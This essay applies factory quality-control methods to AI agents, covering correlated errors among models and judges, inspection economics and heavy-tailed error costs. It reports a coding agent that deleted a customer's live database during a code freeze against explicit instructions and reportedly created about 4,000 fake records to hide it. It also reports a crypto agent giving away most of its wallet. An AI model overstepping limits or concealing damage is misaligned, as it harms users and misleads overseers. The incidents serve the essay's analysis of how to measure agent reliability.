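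The firm might ask the agent how likely it is to be right and use that as the expected value. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having agents rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence matches their average success more closely than older models' did, but they are still poor at telling which tasks they got right. The tracker measures this by how often an agent is more confident about a random success than about a random failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Confidence stated after the task is also a flawed baseline because, if a faulty tool makes the agent less confident, the firm will expect more defects just when it should be noticing them.

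### What a firm could test

Rabanser and colleagues think that more data alone would not solve the problem. In engineering, reliability means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, so engineers have to know what demands the system will face. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to average its failures.

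The variety of tasks is a strong objection to publishing one error rate for an agent in general. The objection is weaker for a single firm, which has its own stream of work and can record what arrives each week. The firm can then test whether its own work behaves like one process. The benchmark studies can't show this, because they use fixed lists of tasks instead of work that arrives over time.

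The firm would sort tasks into types before any agent started on them. Each month it would take new tasks of every type, run each one five times on a copy of its systems, and have people check the answers. It would keep the agents, their tools and their instructions the same throughout. If the error rate for invoice matching stayed within its control limits from month to month, the firm could treat invoice matching as one process, however much individual invoices differed. If the rates drifted, the firm would have grouped together tasks that differ in ways that affect the error rate.

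The firm should then test the chart. It could change the proportions of easy and hard work in one month, and secretly disable one of the agents' tools in another. A chart based on expected defects should signal only in the second month, while an ordinary chart would probably not distinguish the two changes. For common work, the test would need a manageable number of tasks. An error rate of 1% means about ten errors in 1,000 runs, enough for the firm to notice if the rate tripled, provided the errors are spread over many different tasks. Unusual insurance comparisons would be much harder to test, because the firm may see only a handful in a month.

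## Errors that many tasks and many models share

Ten errors in 1,000 tasks may be ten separate mistakes or one mistake made ten times. The error rate is 1% either way, but the repeated mistake needs only one repair instead of ten.

Agent errors can recur in three ways. A model may make the same mistake every time it repeats a task. Different models may make the same mistake on one task. One weakness in a model may also cause errors in many different tasks. For example, an agent may always read the date 03/04 as 4 March, although some suppliers mean 3 April.

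Error correlation measures how much more often two runs fail together than chance would have it. If each run is wrong with probability p, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation between two runs' failures is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Even a small correlation can make shared failures much more common. If each run fails on 5% of tasks, two independent runs both fail on 0.25% of tasks. A correlation of 0.08 raises this to 0.63%. Once one run has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is then about 13% instead of 5%.

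### Repeated runs of one model

A model's repeated runs tend to fail on the same tasks when some tasks are hard for it and others are easy. The correlation between two runs of the same task equals the intraclass correlation, which was between 0.63 and 0.77 for GPT-5 on GAIA.

Errors can be even more strongly correlated when a model makes a single judgement instead of taking many steps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Each model judged each item once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. Between repeated runs of the same model, the median error correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote among three runs therefore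 removed almost none of the loss from wrong decisions.

Li and Hai report latent correlations. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score that falls above or below a cut-off, and they estimate the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. The latent correlation between open models from different families averaged about 0.6, equivalent to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.4 if each model is wrong between a third and half of the time.

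Voting across families can therefore help, but the benefit is limited. Under the same assumptions, if every model is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, the vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

### Different models on the same task

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of different models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Students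 would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Models from the same company, or built on the same base model, agreed on more of their errors. Accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither a company nor a base model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected, but if one model underrates a good candidate, the others are more likely to do so too.

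A firm that asks several models for a verdict needs to know how many independent opinions it is getting. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ the average error correlation between pairs of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The main test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

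9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At a correlation of 0.391, any number of models would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which lowers that limit slightly.

Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of correctness than it looked. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

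*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less correlation among small open models and more among the best ones. Its judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt. The first panel in the table below has five models, each with two prompt styles.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
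| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The correlation of 0.56 may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, because two accurate judges will both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If the key were wrong on 3% of the pairs, two judges who each scored 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.3, even if their real mistakes were independent.

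The effective number of votes describes how precisely a panel measures an average, not how often its majority is right. The three leading models had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right on 93.3% of one set of pairs. The mixed panel had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right on 91.5%. A firm shouldn't add weak judges just to make its panel more diverse.

The average correlation can also hide a cluster of judges with the same bias. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that such a cluster was wrong more and more often. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of votes the panel appeared to be worth rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

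Counting votes as if they were independent can change the result of a comparison. If ten judges each compare two agents on 100 tasks, the firm has 1,000 votes but only 100 tasks. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, the difference between agents was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes were counted, but not when each task was counted once. The two methods disagreed in this way in up to 28% of comparisons. The firm can easily avoid this problem by treating the task as the unit of analysis.

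Correlations for forecasts look higher still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief about the world.

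When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On questions that some models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

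The vote lost partly because of shared errors, but also because it gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the best. It still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a firm that didn't know which model was best would probably have gained from using it. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take to mean that the group "knows" the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

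Models also grade other models more leniently when their mistakes are similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade other models' written answers and found this pattern for every judge, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. This gives some support to the objection that a software factory's builder and inspector may share blind spots. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

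### The Six Sigma Agent's result, recalculated

The Six Sigma Agent puts each small step of a task to a vote of up to 13 runs, and its reported rate of 3.4 defects per million depends on independent errors. Patel and colleagues give a formula for what happens when errors are correlated:

error rate = ρ·p + (1 − ρ)·P(independent)

Here p is the error rate of one run, and P(independent) is the chance that most runs would be wrong if they failed independently. The formula assumes that the runs are all right or all wrong together on a share ρ of the steps and that they fail independently on the rest.

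For 13 runs at 5% error, P(independent) is about 1.03 per million. At the measured correlation of 0.08 between different companies' models, the first term is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 per million, and the second adds about one more. The total is over 1,000 times the Six Sigma target. Five runs would give about 5,100 per million, so going from five runs to 13 would remove only about a fifth of the defects. Voting is still worthwhile, since a single run produces 50,000 defects per million.

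Patel and colleagues conclude that their system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this comes from a reversed subtraction. Setting the error rate in their formula to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

highest tolerable ρ = (0.0000034 − P(independent)) / (p − P(independent))

The paper's formula has p − 0.0000034 in the numerator, which gives one minus the correct limit. For 13 runs, the correct limit is about 0.00005, and the measured correlation is about 1,700 times higher. A limit of 0.99 can't be right, because at that correlation the runs almost always succeed or fail together, so 13 of them are hardly better than one. The paper's example uses 11 runs, which would produce 5.8 defects per million even with independent errors, missing the target of 3.4.

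The figure of 4,000 isn't exact either, because an average correlation doesn't determine how many runs fail at once. Every case in the table has an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.08, and only the pattern of failure differs.

| How the 13 runs share errors | Defects per million |
|---|---|
| Independently (correlation of zero, for comparison) | 1 |
| Each step has its own error rate, drawn from a smooth distribution (the beta-binomial model) | About 1,900 |
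| Hidden scores share a common factor, as in Li and Hai's model | About 2,600 |
| All runs behave as one on 8% of steps (Patel and colleagues' formula) | About 4,000 |
| Whenever two or more runs fail, exactly seven do | About 23,400 |

The last pattern is extreme, but it shows that the formula Patel and colleagues present as an upper limit can be exceeded. To find out which pattern applies, someone would have to count how many of the 13 runs fail on each step.

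All these figures assume that the failing runs give the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differed, the right one could win with fewer than seven votes. That may happen when the answer is a sum of money, which has many possible wrong values. It seems less likely for a choice between a few options, where the models in the Colombian test often made the same mistake.

### Programs written separately

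Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a system runs them all and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, and was then run on a million more.

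Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that people who work separately go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification caused the mistakes.

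Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it. They had originally concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than expected if its versions failed independently, and had not said that nobody should use one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Twenty-three models, run in five agent systems, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

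Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

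Voting still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, while the average across all 17,296 possible groups of three was 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A majority vote removes an error that one program makes alone, but when two of the three share a fault, their wrong answer wins.

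### One blind spot and many tasks

Correlation between tasks affects a firm's totals far more than the same correlation affects a vote, because there are so many tasks. The variance of the number of failures in n tasks is

Var = n·p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a firm runs 1,000 tasks with a 1% error rate and the errors are independent, it expects 10 failures with a standard deviation of about 3. If the correlation between errors on any two tasks is 0.1, it still expects 10 failures, but the standard deviation is about 32. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 10.

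The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 means many weeks with few failures and a few weeks with very many. For example, ten weeks with no failures followed by one with 110 would fit these figures. With this much variation, 1,000 tasks from one week provide about as much evidence about the long-run error rate as ten independent tasks.

The 0.1 is an illustration. Researchers have mostly measured how often models fail together on the same question, so a firm would have to estimate how correlated failures are across its own tasks. It could compare the week-to-week variation in its number of failures to the variation it would expect if tasks failed independently.

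### Worn moulds and common causes

Manufacturing has shared errors too. A worn mould, for example, spoils every part it makes. This makes the inspector's job easier, because a single bad part reveals the fault.

Engineers also plan for common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts meant to back each other up. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three copies of a system. They write that designers of critical hardware don't rely on duplication alone. They also look for ways the copies could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures.

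The simplest model of this kind, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures hits all copies at once. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut. Both pumps will fail together about one time in 1,000, nearly always because of the shared cause, compared with one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Patel and colleagues' formula has the same all-or-nothing form, so the mathematics carries over easily to agents.

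Reviewers of agent work don't know which tasks are likely to share a fault. Factory staff know which parts came from the same mould, and an engineer can see which pumps share a power supply. Suppose the imaginary firm's agents treat credit notes as invoices, and 20 of its 1,000 weekly tasks contain a credit note. If the reviewers knew credit notes were a risk, they could find the fault by checking one of those tasks. If they review 50 tasks at random, they have about a 36% chance of missing all 20 in a given week. Even if they find one failure, they can't immediately tell from it whether it is an isolated slip or which other tasks to check.

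A control chart would not help, because the fault occurs every week and is already part of the average. The chart is much better at catching a fault that comes and goes. In the week with 110 failures, 50 random reviews would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least three defects, which is enough to trigger a signal on a chart with a 1% average defect rate.

Grouping questions by subject, the obvious choice, may also separate errors that have the same cause. Two of the questions that all 15 models missed in the Colombian test came from different areas of law, consumer-protection procedure and the make-up of Congress. Manrique and colleagues attribute both failures to the form of the right answer, which was "both" in one case and "none" in the other.

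Once someone has found a shared fault, though, fixing it eliminates far more failures than fixing an ordinary one. Correcting the circle calculation would fix most of the faulty programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment. If the imaginary firm teaches its agents to recognise credit notes, it prevents about 20 failures every week, and it can search its records for past tasks that contained a credit note.

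### What random reviews can still show

A random sample of finished work remains valid when errors are correlated, because acceptance sampling relies on the random draw and not on the errors being independent. In the week with 110 failures, the reviewers would find five or six on average, correctly indicating a rate of about 11%. In a week without failures, they would find none.

The forecast for the following week is less reliable. Suppose the agents finish 10,000 tasks over ten weeks, and the firm reviews 500 of them and finds no defects. It can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the 10,000 tasks were defective. If errors were independent, the same limit would apply to the agents' future work. But if one week in eleven brings 110 failures, the firm would see ten clean weeks in a row about 39% of the time, and the chance of 110 failures in the eleventh week would still be one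 in eleven.

Shared errors also make disagreement between models a less reliable guide to what people should review. The nine models in Kohli's main test disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Reviewing all of those would have uncovered 251 of the majority's 280 errors. The other 29 were among the unanimous answers, so reviewing only disagreements would have missed them. The firm could send most of the disputed results to reviewers and still draw some of its 50 reviews at random from the undisputed ones.

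### Measuring shared errors before relying on them

Whether the factory's reply works for agents depends on how well people can predict which tasks share a fault. A firm could test this. Before the work begins, its engineers would group tasks they expect to fail together, such as those that come from one supplier, involve one type of document or use one tool. The firm would then leave its models and tools unchanged for 20 weeks while people checked 200 random tasks a week. At a 2% error rate, they would find about 80 failures, and the engineers would trace the cause of each.

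If failures with the same cause nearly always occurred within one of the groups, the firm could inspect a few tasks from each group, as a factory inspects a few parts from each mould. If they were spread across several groups, the firm would need to keep reviewing tasks at random and expect failures it hadn't predicted. It could make the test harder by secretly planting a fault, such as a changed date format, and asking the engineers to predict from the first failure which other tasks would fail.

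When models vote, the firm should measure how often they fail together on its own work instead of multiplying their separate error rates. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring separately how differently models write programs, whether those programs fail on the same inputs, and how much reliability the extra versions add. Programs that look different can still contain the same fault, as many did in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

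Li and Hai's results suggest that such measurements are useful. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of their items and used them to predict the losses from different panels' mistakes on the other half. The predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors. Both halves came from the same four benchmarks, so a firm would still have to check whether correlations measured on past work hold for new work.

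The most convincing way to test a vote is to check its unanimous answers directly. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, but showing a Six Sigma rate would take about 880,000. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

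## Rare errors that cost far more than the rest

If every defect costs the imaginary firm about $200 to fix, its defect rate converts easily into money. At 2%, its 1,000 weekly tasks produce about 20 defects, which cost about $4,000 to fix, and halving the rate saves about $2,000 a week. Even a bad week with 110 defects costs only about $22,000.

Converting a defect rate into an estimate of damage fails when some errors cost far more than others. An agent that misspells 20 names a week has a far higher defect rate than one that sends one $10 million payment to the wrong account in ten years, but it does much less damage. Costs are heavy-tailed when a few rare errors account for much of the total.

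### How heavy a tail can be

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where X is the cost of an error, m the smallest possible cost, x any amount above m, and a the tail index. The lower the index, the more common very large losses are. If m is $100 and a is 2, one error in 100 costs more than $1,000. If a is 1, one error in ten does.

The average cost is am/(a − 1), which holds only if a is above 1. The variance is finite only if a is above 2.

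| Tail index a | Average cost | Variance | Errors above $1 million | Share of damage from the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150 | Finite | 1 in a trillion | 5% |
| 2 | $200 | Infinite | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 1.5 | $300 | Infinite | 1 in a million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1,100 | Infinite | 1 in 25,000 | 66% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 in 10,000 | Not defined |

When a falls to 2, the average cost of an error still exists, but the usual margin of error around it is meaningless because it is calculated from the variance, which is now infinite. A firm's past average can then stay well below the true one for years. When a falls to 1, there is no true average. The firm's recorded average keeps rising as it collects more errors, because occasionally a new error costs more than a large share of the earlier ones combined.

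No firm can lose an infinite amount, so if a is 1, the average depends on the most the firm can lose. A firm that can lose at most $1 million has an average of about $1,020, and one that can lose at most $100 million has an average of about $1,480, although their ordinary errors look the same.

### Taguchi's loss and Deming's rule

Factories often deal with a gentler kind of loss. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer and statistician, argued that a part loses value gradually as it moves away from its target, instead of suddenly when it crosses a tolerance limit. His formula is

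L = k(y − T)²

where y is the measurement, T the target and k a constant that converts the squared deviation into money. Suppose a 20 mm shaft that misses its target by 0.05 mm causes a loss of $10. Then k is $4,000 per square millimetre, and a miss of 0.01 mm costs 40 cents. If the shafts centre on the target, the average loss is k times the variance. Halving the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.01 mm therefore cuts the average loss from $1.60 to $0.40. A manager who reduces variation reliably reduces cost.

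Agent errors don't follow this pattern, because a tiny slip in the output can do great damage. A missing decimal point, for example, turns a payment of $1,250.00 into one of $125,000. Making the agent more consistent doesn't reliably prevent this, since a perfectly consistent agent could make the same expensive mistake on every invoice of a certain kind.

Deming's rule for inspection looks more promising because it uses monetary costs directly. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the defect rate, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of the damage if a defective item gets through. Letting an item pass without inspection costs p × k₂ on average, so the firm should inspect everything if p is above k₁/k₂ and nothing if it is below.

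In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every 60-circuit set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The threshold was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

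Suppose the imaginary firm pays $5 for a review and loses $200 on each defect it misses. The threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%. The firm's defect rate is 2%, so under the rule it would review nothing.

Now suppose that one defect in 10,000 costs $10 million. The average damage is

0.9999 × $200 + 0.0001 × $10,000,000 ≈ $1,200

and the threshold drops to 5/1,200, or about 0.4%. The firm should review everything, because $5,000 of reviews would prevent an average of $24,000 of damage a week.

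The firm is unlikely to discover this from its own records. A record of 500 defects has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of including one of the rare, very costly errors. If it includes none, the average damage comes out at $200, which supports the wrong decision. A single such error raises the average to about $20,200, nearly 17 times the true figure, so no record of that length would show the true average. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, the firm would need to record about 30,000 defects, which is every defect in 29 years of output.

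The rule also has conditions that agent work may not meet. Deming assumed that a final test catches every bad part before the product leaves the factory, but an agent can do damage during the task, before a reviewer sees any result. Papadakis, a quality engineer, adds that the rule does not apply to batches from a process that has gone out of control. A firm that had to keep reviewing all its agents' work would have precedents in manufacturing, because in several of the cases Papadakis analysed, the process never became good enough to stop full inspection.

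### The rule of three

A record with no failures is easy to overrate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 reviews without a failure, that upper bound is still 6%.

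Under the rule, showing a Six Sigma rate of 3.4 errors per million takes about 880,000 trials without an error (3/0.0000034), or 17 years of the firm's work. Weaker claims take far fewer trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, applies the rule to damage and plans a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%.

The rule puts an upper limit on how often a failure happens but doesn't account for its cost. Suppose the firm did complete 880,000 clean tasks, and the failure it feared would cost $10 million. The damage could still average as much as 0.0000034 × $10 million, or $34 a task, which is several times the price of a review. The firm would need about six million clean tasks to bring that limit down to $5 a task.

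Real work must also resemble the trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar limits for agents on multi-step tasks and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a related method for deciding when to stop testing. Testers track an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure they haven't yet seen, and they stop once that limit is low enough. In its simplest form, the method requires independent inputs from one unchanging source, and it too deals with probability instead of cost.

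### Evidence on how much agent errors cost

Rabanser and colleagues graded how serious agents' mistakes were on τ-bench's airline tasks. A language model searched each run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following policy. Most violations were low to moderate in severity, and serious ones were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models committed markedly fewer violations than earlier ones.

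The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as one with high-severity violations on 2.5%. Rabanser and colleagues call safety a "tail phenomenon", so they leave it out of their overall reliability score.

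These results don't show whether harm has a heavy tail. On this scale, exposing every customer's data counts only four times as much as a trivial slip. Each agent also attempted only 26 tasks, five times each. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violation in those 130 runs might still commit one on up to 2.3% of tasks. That limit could be higher, because the rule assumes independent runs and these repeat the same tasks.

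*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) used a finer scale, though for models' answers to factual questions rather than agents' actions. Twenty-one open models answered 10,000 questions, and other models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). For 17 of the 21, severe errors were more common than an exponential curve would predict, but a pure Pareto tail was not the best fit for any of them.

More usefully, the study found that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were each wrong 58.6% of the time, but in the upper part of the scale, errors became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. A firm that compared only their defect rates would miss this difference. The severity grades are not very reliable, since the judging models agreed only moderately, and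 merging the scale's nine levels into five changed the ranking of models a great deal.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but they also see the worst losses rising over the same period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature, claiming they had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

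A rising maximum is weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. If the number of incidents quadruples, the largest will usually cost more even if the distribution of costs hasn't changed. With a tail index of 1.5, it would typically cost about 2.5 times as much. Trout and colleagues write only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control them. Trout has an interest in the subject through working for a company that insures AI agents.

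They also argue that many failures could happen at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce thousands of insurance claims at the same time. These small losses would add up to a very large one for the insurer.

### Two incidents

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software development, deleted a live database belonging to its customer SaaStr. This happened during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed, and after the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, note that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to Trout and colleagues, the agent also created about 4,000 fake records to hide the deletion.

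Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the incident to test its reported cause, which was that development work and the live site shared a database. An agent had to fix a bug in a small application whose tests wiped the live data when run. Current models ran the tests and wiped the data in about half of the sessions. When the researchers gave the tests a temporary database instead, the live data stayed intact in all 15 sessions. Running the tests, a routine step, was therefore destructive only when they used the live database.

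The second incident began in February 2026, when Nik Pash gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of cryptocurrency and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. According to ForkLog, a user then asked it for four units of the currency SOL to pay for an uncle's medical treatment, and the agent sent its entire holding of the token, worth about $250,000. It wrote afterwards that it had meant to send $4.

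Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) also values the transfer at roughly $250,000 and reports that the bot sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values it at about $442,000, but adds that the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even though anyone can look up the transfer on a public ledger.

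Such incidents prove that serious errors happen, but not how often. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events and separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers. We can't calculate a rate from it because nobody reports the tasks that went well. People are also less likely to report minor errors. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures that users described on GitHub, 31% of cases involved data loss and the severity grades clustered towards critical. User complaints would show that pattern even if most agent errors were trivial.

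Some reports are also wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 they collected. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The heavy tail in the cost of agent errors is inferred rather than measured. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models the pricing of agent insurance, takes its loss figures from cyber, software and AI incidents, and treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents would cause a claim.

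Researchers have measured heavy tails in neighbouring fields. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds that the number of power outages in large events roughly follows a Pareto-like law. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the cryptocurrency losses that emergency intervention might have reduced, a clear concentration whether or not the losses follow a power law. The paper reports a close fit to a power law, but the very low p-value it gives in support would normally count against the fit.

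The inference is reasonable for agents with wide access. The damage an error can do depends on what the agent can reach, which ranges from a draft email to a company's main database.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers might not have to wait for a disaster if they can measure how close a model comes to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by estimating the probability that each test input produces a chosen bad output, even if the output never actually appears. Their method has four steps:

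1. For each test input, estimate the probability p of the bad output.
2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the rarer inputs that the model will meet in use.

For example, suppose that one input in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it follows the line, it shrinks by another third each time the inputs become ten times rarer, so one input in 10,000 should have at least about a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 at least about a 1 in 60 chance.

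Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events a hundred times rarer than the test could show, but the margin is still wide for a firm deciding whether to pay for reviews, because a tenfold error in the probability means a tenfold error in the expected damage. The method also requires someone to specify the bad output in advance, and it forecasts how likely that output is but not how much damage it would do.

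Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs and the real ones come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this isn't enough for an accurate forecast. The forecast will be too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line implies. It can also be much too low if the riskiest kind of input is so rare that the test contains none. Suppose one in 5,000 of the imaginary firm's tasks gives an agent access to a live database. A random test of 500 tasks has a 90% chance of including no such task, and its scores may then provide no information about the risk of those tasks.

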